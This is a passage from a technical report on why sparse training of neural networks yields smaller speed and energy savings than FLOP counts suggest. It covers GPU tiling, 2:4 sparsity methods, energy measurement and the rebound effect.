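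Tensor Cores do the arithmetic inside a tile. One instruction operates on whole matrices of 8 × 16 or 16 × 16 numbers, according to *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026), a University of Toronto doctoral thesis. The chip could skip a 16 × 16 block of weights only if all 256 were zero. With 90 per cent of the weights at zero in random positions, that happens for about two blocks in a trillion. Even at 99 per cent sparsity, only about 8 per cent of the blocks are empty, so the chip still multiplies by nearly all of the zeros.

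A program can store only the nonzero weights and their positions. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, each position takes at least 12 bits, on top of 16 bits for the weight. Loading activations also becomes less efficient, because at 10 per cent density each activation loaded for a tile contributes to about 13 outputs instead of 128.

Scattered weights don't fit the Tensor Cores either, so the general-purpose cores usually do the work. On an H100, these reach about 67 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, a fifteenth of the Tensor Cores' 16-bit peak. They would have to skip more than 93 per cent of the weights just to match the speed of dense multiplication on the Tensor Cores, even if finding the positions took no time. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, likewise conclude that unstructured sparsity cannot reach the efficiency of dense operations on current hardware,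 where fetching a number from memory takes far longer than multiplying it.

### When arithmetic is the limit and when memory is

An H100's main memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and its Tensor Cores perform up to 989 trillion FLOPs per second. To use the Tensor Cores fully, a program must perform about 295 FLOPs for every byte it moves. This ratio is called arithmetic intensity. Memory traffic determines the running time of a program whose arithmetic intensity is below about 295, while arithmetic determines it at higher intensities.

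For example, a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights in 16-bit format needs 5.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs to process 16,384 tokens. The chip moves about 302 megabytes, including 34 megabytes of weights, so the intensity is about 1,800 FLOPs per byte. For a single token, the chip loads the same weights but performs only 34 million FLOPs, so the intensity is about 1. Mozaffari therefore recommends sparsity for training, which is limited by arithmetic, and numbers with fewer bits for generating text, which is limited by memory bandwidth.

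Training also includes steps with low arithmetic intensity, such as normalisation and the update rule. The intensity below which memory speed limits a step has risen from about 150 FLOPs per byte on the A100 to 295 on the H100, because NVIDIA sped up arithmetic more than memory.

Software overhead can also limit speed. A server's CPU has to launch each operation on the GPU, which takes a fixed amount of time. Fernandez and colleagues found that small batches of text took equally long to process whatever their size, because the GPU was waiting for instructions. The Funnel Transformer, a language model that uses fewer operations than BERT by shortening the text between layers, was still slower. These tests ran models that were already trained. The large batches used in training mostly hide the overhead, but small experiments with many extra steps for masks or routing may be slowed by it.

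### Peak speeds "with sparsity"

Since 2020, NVIDIA has advertised two peak speeds for its data-centre chips. The higher one applies only to matrices with 2:4 sparsity. For 16-bit numbers, the specifications in trillions of FLOP/s are:

| Chip | Dense | "With sparsity" |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 |

The H100's sparse peak figure counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them. At that peak, the chip still executes about 989 trillion FLOPs per second, but it processes a matrix twice as large in the same time.

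A chip's sparse peak has no practical meaning for an ordinary dense run. It is twice the dense peak, so using the wrong column halves or doubles an estimate. The chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 35 per cent of their dense 16-bit peak, or about 17 per cent of the sparse one.

### How the hardware uses 2:4 sparsity

The third row of the small matrix at the start of this report was 1, 0, 0, −3. In packed form, the chip stores the values 1 and −3 and their positions, first and fourth. Identifying one of four positions takes two bits, so a group of four 16-bit weights takes 36 bits instead of 64, or 44 per cent less.

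With the inputs 5, 1, 2 and 3, the core reads the positions, picks out 5 and 3, and computes 1 × 5 − 3 × 3 = −4, as before. It performs two multiplications per group instead of four, which doubles its theoretical speed. The fixed pattern makes this possible because every group holds the same number of values, so the core never has to search for the next one.

Measured speedups are smaller. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, a paper by researchers at Meta, reports that 2:4 sparsity made a multiplication the same size as the one in the 16,384-token layer above at most 1.5 times as fast. It gives 1.4 to 1.5 times as the usual range. Converting the weights to the packed format took negligible time.

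The paper doesn't break down the rest of the loss. One likely cause is that packing shrinks only the weights. It reduces the 302 megabytes of traffic in the example by just 5 per cent, and the chip has to deliver activations to the Tensor Cores twice as fast to double their output.

### Why the backward pass needs a second pattern

Training uses each weight matrix in two directions. The forward pass sums along its rows, while passing the error back sums along its columns. The zeros must follow the 2:4 pattern in the direction of the sum, and a matrix can satisfy the rule in one direction and break it in the other:

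```
| 2  1  0  0 |
| 3  5  0  0 |
| 1  4  0  0 |
| 6  2  0  0 |
```

Every row has two non-zeros, but the first two columns have four each. The hardware can speed up the forward multiplication with this matrix but not the backward one.

One solution is a transposable mask, which follows the rule along both rows and columns. Of the 1,296 masks that keep exactly two weights in each row of a 4 × 4 block, only 90 also keep two in each column. This restriction may force training to drop weights it would otherwise have kept. Another solution is to prune the matrix again for the backward pass, which makes the gradients slightly inaccurate.

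Neither solution speeds up the third multiplication, which computes the gradients of the weights by multiplying activations by errors. It doesn't involve the weights, so zeros among them can't make it faster. If the other two multiplications run 1.5 times as fast, the three together run only 3 ÷ (1/1.5 + 1/1.5 + 1) ≈ 1.29 times as fast. A larger speedup requires making the activations or errors sparse as well.

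### From one multiplication to the whole run

Suppose that a fraction p of the running time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same. The end-to-end speedup is

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the work that takes up half of a training run's time becomes 1.5 times as fast, the whole run becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1.5) = 1.2 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the whole run would be only twice as fast.

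| Share of the run affected | 1.5× multiplication | 2× multiplication | Multiplication takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.36 | 1.67 | 5.0 |

Mozaffari measured how the training time of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights divides up on one H100, using 4,096 tokens per step. Linear layers took 51.8 per cent of the time, and the parts of attention outside those layers took 9.6 per cent. With more tokens per step, the linear layers' share would probably rise, because the time needed to update the weights doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

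### Meta's recipe

Meta's researchers tried to speed up all six matrix multiplications in the feed-forward block, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. They used 2:4 sparse weights for two of them and sparse activations for the other four.

The method applies soft thresholding to the weights. In each group of four, it finds the second-smallest absolute value and moves every weight towards zero by that amount, stopping at zero. The group 5, −3, 2, 1 becomes 3, −1, 0, 0. A weight is therefore at zero when it enters or leaves the mask, so the loss changes smoothly. If the method only deleted the two smallest weights, the network's output would jump whenever two weights of similar size changed places in the ranking.

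The researchers used a ReLU followed by squaring, and more than 90 per cent of the resulting activations were already zero. The 2:4 pattern can skip only half of the positions, so they turned to a coarser pattern called Venom. It divides a matrix into blocks, keeps four columns in each block and applies 2:4 sparsity to those four. If the blocks are 16 columns wide, two entries in 16 remain, which is 87.5 per cent sparsity. Multiplications in this format ran about six to seven times as fast as dense ones.

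For this to work, neighbouring tokens must use the same columns. The method therefore sorts the neurons into clusters, usually 16, and a router assigns each token to the clusters that suit it, much as in a mixture-of-experts model. It then reorders the tokens to put those with the same assignment next to each other.

Sparsity throughout the run made the 1-billion-weight model slightly worse. Its average score on six tests fell from 52.7 to 50.8 per cent (the paper prints 46.7, but the six scores it lists average 50.8). Sparse weights did most of the damage. Making both weight matrices sparse raised the loss from 2.758 to 2.844. Making only the activations sparse raised it to 2.789 with the Venom pattern and did no harm with the plain 2:4 pattern.

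Finishing with dense steps restored the quality:

| | 1 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse steps, then dense steps | 30,000 + 30,000 | 10,000 + 38,000 |
| Loss, dense training | 2.758 | 1.863 |
| Loss, Meta's recipe | 2.755 | 1.866 |
| Average test score, dense training | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Average test score, Meta's recipe | 52.7% | 65.2% |
| Reported speedup | 1.352 | 1.387 |

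The quality results come from real training runs, but the speedups are estimates. The researchers timed single multiplications and calculated from those timings that a sparse step would be 2.2 times as fast as a dense one. For the smaller model, this gives an overall speedup of 60,000 ÷ (30,000 + 30,000/2.2) ≈ 1.38, close to the reported figure.

The figure for the larger model can't be right if the step counts are correct. The 38,000 dense steps alone take 38/48 of the time of a dense run, so the speedup could be at most 48/38 ≈ 1.26 even if the sparse steps took no time. If the 10,000 sparse steps ran 2.2 times as fast as dense ones, the speedup would be 1.13. A speedup of 1.387 would require just over half of the steps to be sparse, as in the smaller model. Swapping the two counts would give 1.76, so that doesn't explain the figure either. The version of *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* dated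 5 February 2026 contains no explanation, and its summary claims speedups of 1.4 to 1.7.

The factor of 2.2 also looks too high. Two of the feed-forward block's multiplications run 1.5 times as fast and four run six times as fast, so the block takes a third of its former time. The whole step would be 2.2 times as fast only if the block originally took about 80 per cent of the step's time. The paper gives the block's share of operations as up to 50 per cent in its summary and up to 80 per cent in a later passage.

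In models of this shape, the feed-forward block has two thirds of each layer's weights. At the text length used, 8,192 tokens, comparing pairs of tokens adds a third to the smaller model's operations and a sixth to the larger one's. The block therefore accounts for about 50 per cent of the smaller model's operations and 57 per cent of the larger one's. If time is proportional to operations, the recipe speeds up training by a factor of about 1.2 for the smaller model and 1.09 for the larger.

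If a developer could stop dense training a few per cent early with no measurable loss, much of a 1.09-fold speedup would disappear.

### FST and SLoPe

Two earlier methods also aimed for actual speedups from 2:4 sparsity. FST, from *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity* (2024), uses transposable masks and ends with a dense phase. In the paper's analysis, dense steps improved quality more at the end of training than at the beginning, which agrees with Meta's experience. The researchers also identified two bottlenecks outside the multiplications, pruning the weights and computing gated activation functions, which combine two sets of activations. They wrote special GPU programs for both.

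SLoPe, which Mozaffari describes in the thesis, prunes the weights a second time for the backward pass. If the zeros in different rows are independent, this removes about 19 per cent of the remaining weights from the backward multiplication. To recover accuracy, SLoPe adds low-rank adapters for the last 1 per cent of training. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a layer's weights. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a pair with an inner dimension of 64 adds 3 per cent more weights.

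| Method | Weights in the backward pass | End of training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FST | Same transposable mask | Dense steps | Dense |
| SLoPe | Pruned a second time | Adapters added for the last 1% | Sparse, with adapters |
| Meta's recipe | Transpose pruned separately | Dense steps | Dense |

Mozaffari reports that SLoPe makes training up to 1.25 times as fast, and up to 1.14 times as fast for OPT-66B, a Meta language model with 66 billion weights. These results are close to what we would expect from the limits above. If linear layers take 52 per cent of the time and sparsity makes their three multiplications 1.29 times as fast, the whole run becomes 1.13 times as fast.

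SLoPe's finished model also runs up to 1.34 times as fast. FST and Meta's recipe end with dense steps, so their finished models lack this speedup. A developer who expects heavy use of the model might value it more than the shorter training.

A simpler alternative is to halve the inner width of the feed-forward blocks. This saves as much arithmetic as 2:4 sparsity, works on any chip, and produced better models than most 2:4 training methods published before FST.

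### Chips built for scattered zeros

Cerebras makes a processor, built from a whole silicon wafer, that can skip zeros in any position. Its third generation has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory spread among them, so data travels only a short distance. The weights stream in from outside, and each non-zero weight triggers its own multiplication by a list of activations. Zeros are never sent, so they take up no time.

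Cerebras's design doesn't need to reuse a weight within a tile, because its memory is fast enough to supply the activations for each weight separately. For one matrix multiplication with the dimensions of a GPT-3 layer, the company has published speedups close to the theoretical values at a range of sparsity levels.

A single multiplication is only part of a training run, so speeding it up has a limited effect on total training time, on a wafer-scale chip as well as on a GPU. The equal-compute experiments also suggest that, with plenty of training text, skipping every multiplication by zero would save at most about half of the compute. A wafer-scale machine would therefore lower the bill only if it cost less than twice as much as GPUs with the same dense speed.

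### Half the operations at the same speed

Xu and colleagues provide a recent example of a theoretical saving that brought no speedup. They timed training steps for the pruned versions of their 8-billion-weight model on Google's TPU v4 chips. The operations are for one forward pass over 2,048 tokens:

| Model | Trillion FLOPs | Training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.9 | 1.0 |
| Half of the individual weights removed | 16.5 | 1.0 |
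| 2:4 sparsity | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| Half of the layers removed | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Narrower layers | 19.1 | 1.4 |

The sparse models needed the fewest operations in theory but were the slowest. The TPU v4 has no circuits for sparse matrices, so it multiplied by every zero. On an NVIDIA chip, the 2:4 model could have run faster, but the one with scattered zeros could not.

Even among dense models, the number of operations was a poor guide to training speed. A model with fewer layers and one with narrower layers both needed 9.8 trillion FLOPs, but the model with fewer layers trained 4.2 times as fast as the original and the narrower one only 2.4 times as fast. Layers have to run one after another, so removing some shortens the sequence. Narrowing them only makes the matrices smaller, and smaller matrices may not use all of the chip's circuits.

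The speed came at the expense of quality, since removing whole layers also gave the worst perplexity after retraining.

### Different measures, different rankings

In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues coined the term "efficiency misnomer" for the assumption that a model that looks efficient by parameter count, FLOPs or speed must also be efficient by the other two. They compared models on all three measures and found that the rankings changed with the measure.

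One example is the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens. Larger patches mean fewer tokens:

| Patch size | Parameters | FLOPs per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 86.5 million | 78.5 billion | 7.17 ms |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 million | 17.6 billion | 1.30 ms |
| 32 × 32 | 88.2 million | 4.4 billion | 0.39 ms |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 million | 0.9 billion | 0.11 ms |

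The model with the most parameters is the fastest, 65 times as fast as the one with the fewest. FLOPs and time fall together in this comparison, but not in another between a 48-layer vision transformer and a shallower, wider one. These two need about the same number of FLOPs, and the deep one looks better by that measure, but the wide one is no worse when judged by speed because it can do more of its work in parallel. EfficientNets, a family of image networks designed to need few FLOPs, are among the best for accuracy per FLOP, but Swin Transformers are more accurate at a given speed.

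Dehghani and colleagues note that sparsity can cut a network's theoretical FLOPs by orders of magnitude without an equally large speedup. They say this also applies to mixtures of experts, which spend time on routing. They also object to claims that a new method is almost as good as an old one while needing far fewer resources to train, because nobody may have tuned the old one to use fewer resources.

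Speed is also an imperfect measure because it depends on the chip, the software and the programmers' skill, so a slow result may reflect a poor implementation of a good idea. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting all the measures and limiting claims about efficiency to the set-up tested.

The link between FLOPs and time can be irregular, as a replication on newer hardware shows. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) used an RTX 4090 from 2022 to repeat an earlier study of convolutional layers, which had used a much slower laptop GPU from 2019. They measured how long a forward pass took as they changed the layer's dimensions.

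One test enlarged the grid of weights and shrank the image so that the number of FLOPs stayed constant. The running time rose steeply, although it would have stayed constant if it depended only on FLOPs. Then, for a layer with 150 channels, it suddenly dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds. (The paper reports a fall of about 47 per cent, but the correct figure is 36 per cent.) After the drop, this layer was faster than one with 100 channels, which needs less than half as many operations. A likely reason for the drop is that NVIDIA's software switched to a different algorithm.

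In another test, the researchers added output channels one at a time. Running time rose in jumps rather than steadily, and layers whose number of channels was a multiple of four ran 17 to 20 per cent faster than the others. Three of the five largest jumps came at 257, 385 and 513 channels, each one more than a multiple of 128. Tiles 128 channels wide would produce these jumps, because the 257th channel needs a third tile and leaves it almost empty. Removing a few channels can therefore save the time taken by a whole tile, or no time.

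The original study proposed a formula for converting FLOPs into time, with constants fitted to each chip. Barba Roque and Cruz fitted it to their own hardware, and it underestimated most of the times. In one test, the typical error was between 48 and 82 per cent of the range of measurements. Some of the error may come from details missing from the original study, which they had to replace with assumptions. But a smooth formula also can't reproduce sudden jumps in training time, which depend on the chip and the software version. Only timing the training on the intended hardware shows how much a sparse method speeds it up.

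## Whether fewer operations mean less electricity

Electricity use is power multiplied by time, and a change in how a network trains can raise one while lowering the other. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that increasing an image network's batch size from 512 to 4,096 raised the server's power draw by 1 kilowatt but cut training energy to a quarter, because training finished much sooner.

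A network that needs fewer operations can also draw less power but take longer to train. Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026), in *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, trained seven image networks on two NVIDIA P100 chips. ConvNeXt-Tiny needs about a quarter of the FLOPs of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Training ConvNeXt-Tiny took 17 per cent longer, but the chips drew 242 watts on average, compared with 333 for the transformer, so the run used 85 per cent as much energy. ConvNeXt does little arithmetic on each number it loads, so the chips spent much of the time waiting for memory.

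### What a chip spends energy on

Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, calculate the energy of a run from the work the chip does and the power it draws whatever it is doing:

energy = Σ (amount of each activity × energy per unit) + constant power × time

The activities are FLOPs and bytes moved. For NVIDIA's A100, the team took these prices from published measurements and specifications, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

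| Activity | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP in a Tensor Core | 0.70 pJ |
| The same FLOP on zeros that only fill up a tile | 0.37 pJ |
| One 16-bit FLOP in a general-purpose core | 13 pJ |
| One byte from the memory next to the cores | 13 pJ |
| One byte from the cache that all cores share | 38 pJ |
| One byte from main memory | 105 pJ |
| One byte sent to another GPU | 64 pJ |

For training runs, the calculated energy differed from the measured energy by 3.0 to 4.4 per cent on average.

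Fetching a byte from main memory takes as much energy as 150 FLOPs in a Tensor Core. Large matrix multiplications reduce the energy spent on memory by reusing each byte. In the previous section's example, a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights that processes 16,384 tokens, the arithmetic takes 0.38 joules and the main memory traffic only 0.03. But the chip also fetches the same numbers from the shared cache again for each tile that uses them. With tiles of 128 by 128, this traffic totals 8.7 gigabytes and takes 0.33 joules, nearly as much as the arithmetic.

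When a network's zero weights are scattered, the multiplication usually runs on general-purpose cores, which use 18 times as much energy per FLOP as Tensor Cores. Software would therefore have to skip about 95 per cent of the weights before the remaining arithmetic used less energy than the dense multiplication on Tensor Cores.

The energy needed for arithmetic has also fallen faster than the energy needed for memory access. According to *Exstill* (2026), the energy per arithmetic operation fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations of chips. The energy per access fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4 for small on-chip memories and did not fall for external memory over a conventional interface. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) estimates that a 64-bit access to such external memory takes about 1,300 picojoules, roughly 1,000 times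 the energy of a 32-bit operation. The same access takes 250 to 450 picojoules with the high-bandwidth memory on data-centre GPUs. For the H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses 0.52 picojoules per FLOP and 93 picojoules per byte from main memory, 26 and 11 per cent below the A100 figures.

The energy used by a chip's constant power draw depends only on how long the run lasts. An idle A40, another NVIDIA chip, draws about 70 watts, according to *FCDC* (2026). In short attention tests on that chip, the measured energy was at least 20 times the amount predicted from arithmetic and memory traffic alone, mainly because of this idle power.

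### Half the FLOPs for more than half the energy

Suppose that a dense run spends 40 units of energy on arithmetic, 40 on moving data and 20 on constant power. A sparse version needs half the FLOPs. Its energy depends on what happens to the data traffic and the running time:

| Sparse run | Arithmetic | Data | Constant power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and time also halve | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
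| Time halves, traffic stays the same | 20 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Traffic and time stay the same | 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| The chip multiplies by the zeros | 31 | 40 | 20 | 91 |
| Traffic and time rise by half | 20 | 60 | 30 | 110 |

In the fourth row, software only simulates sparsity with a mask. This may still save a little energy, because a multiplication by zero switches fewer circuits. The figure of 31 units is based on the assumption that each such operation uses 0.37 picojoules instead of 0.70.

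This saving is uncertain when the zeros are scattered. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites tests in which the values in the matrices, including how many were zero, changed a GPU's power draw by almost 40 per cent while the running time stayed the same. But *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that power draw depends less on the values than on how much they change from one row or column to the next. A chip processing a matrix that was half zeros in a checkerboard pattern still drew its full rated power. A sparse mask with zeros in random positions also makes neighbouring values differ, so it may save less than the fourth row suggests.

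Lowering the chips' power without shortening the run also saves a smaller percentage of the whole data centre's electricity than of the chips'. In Epoch AI's breakdown for GB200 systems, the GPUs draw 57 per cent of the computing equipment's power. Cutting GPU power by 20 per cent would therefore lower the site's total by about 11 per cent, if cooling fell in proportion. A run that finishes 20 per cent sooner at the same average power uses 20 per cent less electricity across all the equipment.

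### The same FLOPs with fewer bits

Lower number precision reduces energy without changing the FLOP count. Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, list the energy of single operations on 7-nanometre chips. A 32-bit multiplication takes 1.31 picojoules and an addition 0.38, for a total of 1.69. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the same two FLOPs take 0.32. If the chip multiplies in 16 bits but adds in 32, they take 0.59, about a third of the 32-bit figure. Shorter numbers save a lot of energy in multiplication because the size of the circuit grows with the square of the number of significant digits. Using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones also halves the bytes the chip has to move.

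*FCDC* reports a smaller measured gain for a whole program on the A40. Storing the weights of the language model Mistral-7B in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered the power during text generation from about 260 watts to about 173. Generation was up to 15 per cent slower, and the energy per token fell by a factor of about 1.3.

### How researchers measure energy

The simplest way to estimate training energy is to multiply the hardware's rated power by the hours of training. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) compared such estimates with measured energy for a range of training runs. Using the rating of the GPUs alone, which leaves out the rest of the server, gave a lower bound with a mean error of 22 per cent. Using the rating of the whole server gave an upper bound with a mean error of 42 per cent.

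Servers seldom reach their rated power. The server in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* was rated at 10.2 kilowatts but peaked at 8.4 in a stress test. Its median power while training a Llama model was 7.9 kilowatts, or 77 per cent of the rating. This is close to Epoch AI's assumption for Grok 4 that average power was 75 per cent of the maximum.

NVIDIA's chips also have a built-in power sensor, which researchers usually read with nvidia-smi. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested the sensor on more than 70 GPUs, compared its readings with those of an external meter, and found errors of up to 5 per cent in either direction. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power during only a quarter of the running time. For one program that ran in short bursts, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Better measuring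 practice reduced the error in measured energy by 35 per cent on average. The gaps in coverage matter less for a training run that draws steady power for weeks than for a comparison between sparse and dense multiplications that last a few milliseconds.

Software packages combine such readings with estimates for other parts of the machine. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) compared several of them with wattmeters on three machines:

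| Tool | Reported energy as a share of the wattmeter's |
|---|---|
| CodeCarbon | 80–102% |
| CarbonTracker | 64–85% |
| Eco2AI | 50–68% |

Part of the gap arises because some tools are designed to count the training program's energy use rather than the whole machine's.

A meter between the plug and the wall socket measures the electricity used by the whole machine, but not by the building's cooling. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) used a basic meter, of a type that costs less than €10, and recorded its display with a camera. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a laboratory meter, accurate to about 0.1%, on a server with four H100 GPUs.

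A constant error largely cancels out when researchers compare a sparse run with a dense one on the same machine. But multiplying rated power by hours assumes that both runs draw the same power, so any energy saving calculated this way is just the time saving.

### FLOPs against measured joules

When researchers enlarge a network without changing its design, energy use tends to rise with the number of operations (FLOPs). *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) scaled a simple network from 1 to 30 layers and found that FLOPs, running time and energy all grew linearly. Energy follows FLOPs less closely across different designs. In the seven networks that Cortes and colleagues trained, the correlation between FLOPs and energy was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Two networks with nearly equal FLOPs differed in energy by a factor of 3.1. The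 largest network needed about 300 times as many FLOPs as the smallest but used only 22 times as much energy.

Time was a better guide to energy use. The correlation between them, calculated from the figures that Cortes and colleagues list, is 0.97. They trained each network only once, on a type of chip that is now old, so the exact figures may not carry over. But time is not a reliable substitute for measuring energy. Karfakis and colleagues compared runs on A100 GPUs, including both training and the use of finished models, and found some that took within 10 per cent of the same time but differed in energy per GPU by a factor of up to 6.6.

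The link between FLOPs and energy can also depend on the task. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) measured the energy used to run small models that analyse program code. FLOPs correlated clearly with energy when the models looked for security flaws, but the correlation was not statistically significant when they looked for duplicated code (p = 0.17).

*Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives more support for estimating energy use from operation counts. Its FLOP-based formula for image generators carried over from some model designs to others, and between two types of GPU. These models spend most of their computation repeating one step, removing noise from the image, which probably makes their energy use easier to predict than that of a mixed group of networks.

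Getzner, Charpentier and Günnemann (2023), in *Accuracy Is Not the Only Metric That Matters*, show that operation counts can predict energy use well for single layers but poorly for whole networks. They measured forward passes on an ordinary processor. For linear and convolutional layers with random dimensions, the number of operations predicted energy almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. When they added up the predictions for the layers of four well-known image networks, the R² fell to 0.35, and most estimates were too high. The measured energies of the layers did add up to the total. The error came from the predictions for convolutional layers, whose dimensions in real networks were unlike most of the random ones.

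The operation count is therefore a riskier guide to electricity use for a method that saves FLOPs by changing the shape of the computation than for one that only makes the network smaller. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues replaced the weight matrices of ResNet-50 with products of thinner ones, which cut the FLOPs significantly but made the network slower. At the same power, it would have used more electricity. Sparse training also changes the shape of the computation, but these studies varied the size or design of networks, not their sparsity.

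### Sakana AI and NVIDIA's experiment

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues from Sakana AI and NVIDIA tested sparsity directly in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026). They trained language models with 0.5 to 2 billion weights in which more than 99 per cent of the activations inside the feed-forward blocks are zero, although the weights stay dense.

Each block has three weight matrices, called gate, up and down. For a token with activations x, the block computes

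h = ReLU(x · W_gate) ⊙ (x · W_up)

y = h · W_down

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If the ReLU gives zero for an entry, that entry of h is zero whatever W_up contributes. The chip can then skip one column of W_up and one row of W_down.

To get more zeros, the team added a penalty to the loss equal to a small coefficient times the average absolute value of the entries of h. The penalty pushes small activations down as strongly as large ones, so training keeps shrinking weak activations until the ReLU sets them to zero. At the recommended coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 29 non-zero entries out of 5,632 per token in each block, compared with 911 without the penalty.

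The gate multiplication stays dense because its result determines where the zeros are. It runs on Tensor Cores in tiles, as usual. Older storage formats pack the non-zeros of a whole row together, so packing has to wait until every tile in the row is finished. The team's format, TwELL, lets the software pack the non-zeros within each tile before the tile leaves the fast memory. In training, a few tokens activate far more entries than the average, so the software stores most tokens in a compact table with room for 128 entries each and sends the rest to a dense matrix. The backward pass reuses the stored positions and can skip zeros in all of the block's multiplications.

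The team compared each sparse model with a dense one of the same size:

| Weights | Forward speed | Forward time per token | Forward energy per token | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +17.0% | −14.5% | −11.8% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | +18.1% | −15.3% | −14.6% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | +18.8% | −15.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | +20.5% | −17.0% | −17.0% | +21.9% |

The time column is calculated from the speeds. At 2 billion weights, the sparse model ran at 1.205 times the dense model's speed, so each token took 1/1.205 = 0.83 of the time. Energy per token also fell to 0.83, so almost all of the energy saving came from the shorter processing time. Power, which is energy per token multiplied by tokens per second, was about 690 watts for both models. In the smaller models, energy fell slightly less than time, so the sparse versions drew a little more power. Separate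 measurements at 1.5 billion weights show a wider gap: speed rose by 17.9 per cent, but energy fell by only 12.1 per cent.

Much of the theoretical saving in operations did not translate into lower electricity use. Based on the dimensions that Cetin and colleagues list for the largest model, the up and down multiplications account for about 40 per cent of the operations in a forward pass. The chip skipped nearly all of them, but time and energy fell by only 17 per cent. Over a whole training step, it skipped about 53 per cent of the operations, and the time fell by 18 per cent.

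Part of that 18 per cent came from larger batches. Storing fewer activations freed memory, which the team used to process more text at once, so peak memory was 22 per cent higher for the largest sparse model than for the dense one. At 1.5 billion weights, where peak memory fell by 28 per cent, training was only 11.6 per cent faster. At 0.5 billion, the overhead of handling the sparse format outweighed the saving.

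Cetin and colleagues report energy figures only for the forward pass. For training, they report speed and memory. If the power draw stayed the same, the largest model would have needed about 18 per cent less electricity to train and the smallest slightly more. But larger batches can raise the power draw, as they did for the image network at the start of this section. GLaM's developers did publish the electricity used in training, but their comparison with GPT-3 also involved different chips.

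The sparse models were also slightly worse. At 1.5 billion weights, the average test score fell from 46.4 to 46.2 per cent, which could be chance, but the loss rose from 2.255 to 2.297. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, doubling the length of training lowered the loss by about 0.06. Those were different models trained for much longer, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a dense run could have stopped well before the end and still matched the sparse model's loss. That might have saved as much electricity as sparsity did, but Cetin and colleagues did not include such a run.

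### Savings on simulated chips

Specialized chips could bring larger savings. *SparseTrain* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents a chip design for training image networks and tests it in a simulator. The chip skips zeros in the activations and in the gradients passed backward between layers.

The method creates more zeros among these gradients by rounding small ones at random. With a threshold of 0.1, a gradient of 0.03 has a 30 per cent chance of becoming 0.1 and otherwise becomes 0, so its average is still 0.03. At a target sparsity of 90 per cent, ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet was almost unchanged at 68.7 per cent. The accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, fell from 56.4 to 39.6 per cent when the team raised the target to 99 per cent.

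On average, the simulated chip trained 2.7 times as fast as the dense baseline and was 2.2 times as energy-efficient. Training therefore took 37 per cent of the baseline's time and 45 per cent of its energy. Energy again fell by less than time, so average power rose by about a quarter.

These results are weaker evidence than measurements on an H100. A simulator includes only the costs that its designers modelled, and these networks are far smaller than a language model that needs thousands of connected chips. The choice of baseline can also inflate the result. Dai and colleagues cite EIE, a chip design for running pruned networks, which achieved 13 times the speed and 3,400 times the energy efficiency of a GPU running the same network unpruned. Speed accounts for a factor of 13, and the remaining factor of about 260 comes from lower power draw. A small specialised chip would draw far less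 power than a GPU even on a dense network.

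## Whether cheaper training lowers the total bill

A method that halves the cost of training a model halves the total bill only if developers go on training the same models as before. Cheaper training may lead them to train more, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If a method saves 100 GWh and developers respond with 40 GWh of extra training, the rebound is 40 per cent. When the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, total energy use rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

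William Stanley Jevons described in *The Coal Question* (1865) how more efficient steam engines had made coal more attractive as a fuel and opened up new uses for it, so Britain burned more. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his rule that "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption".

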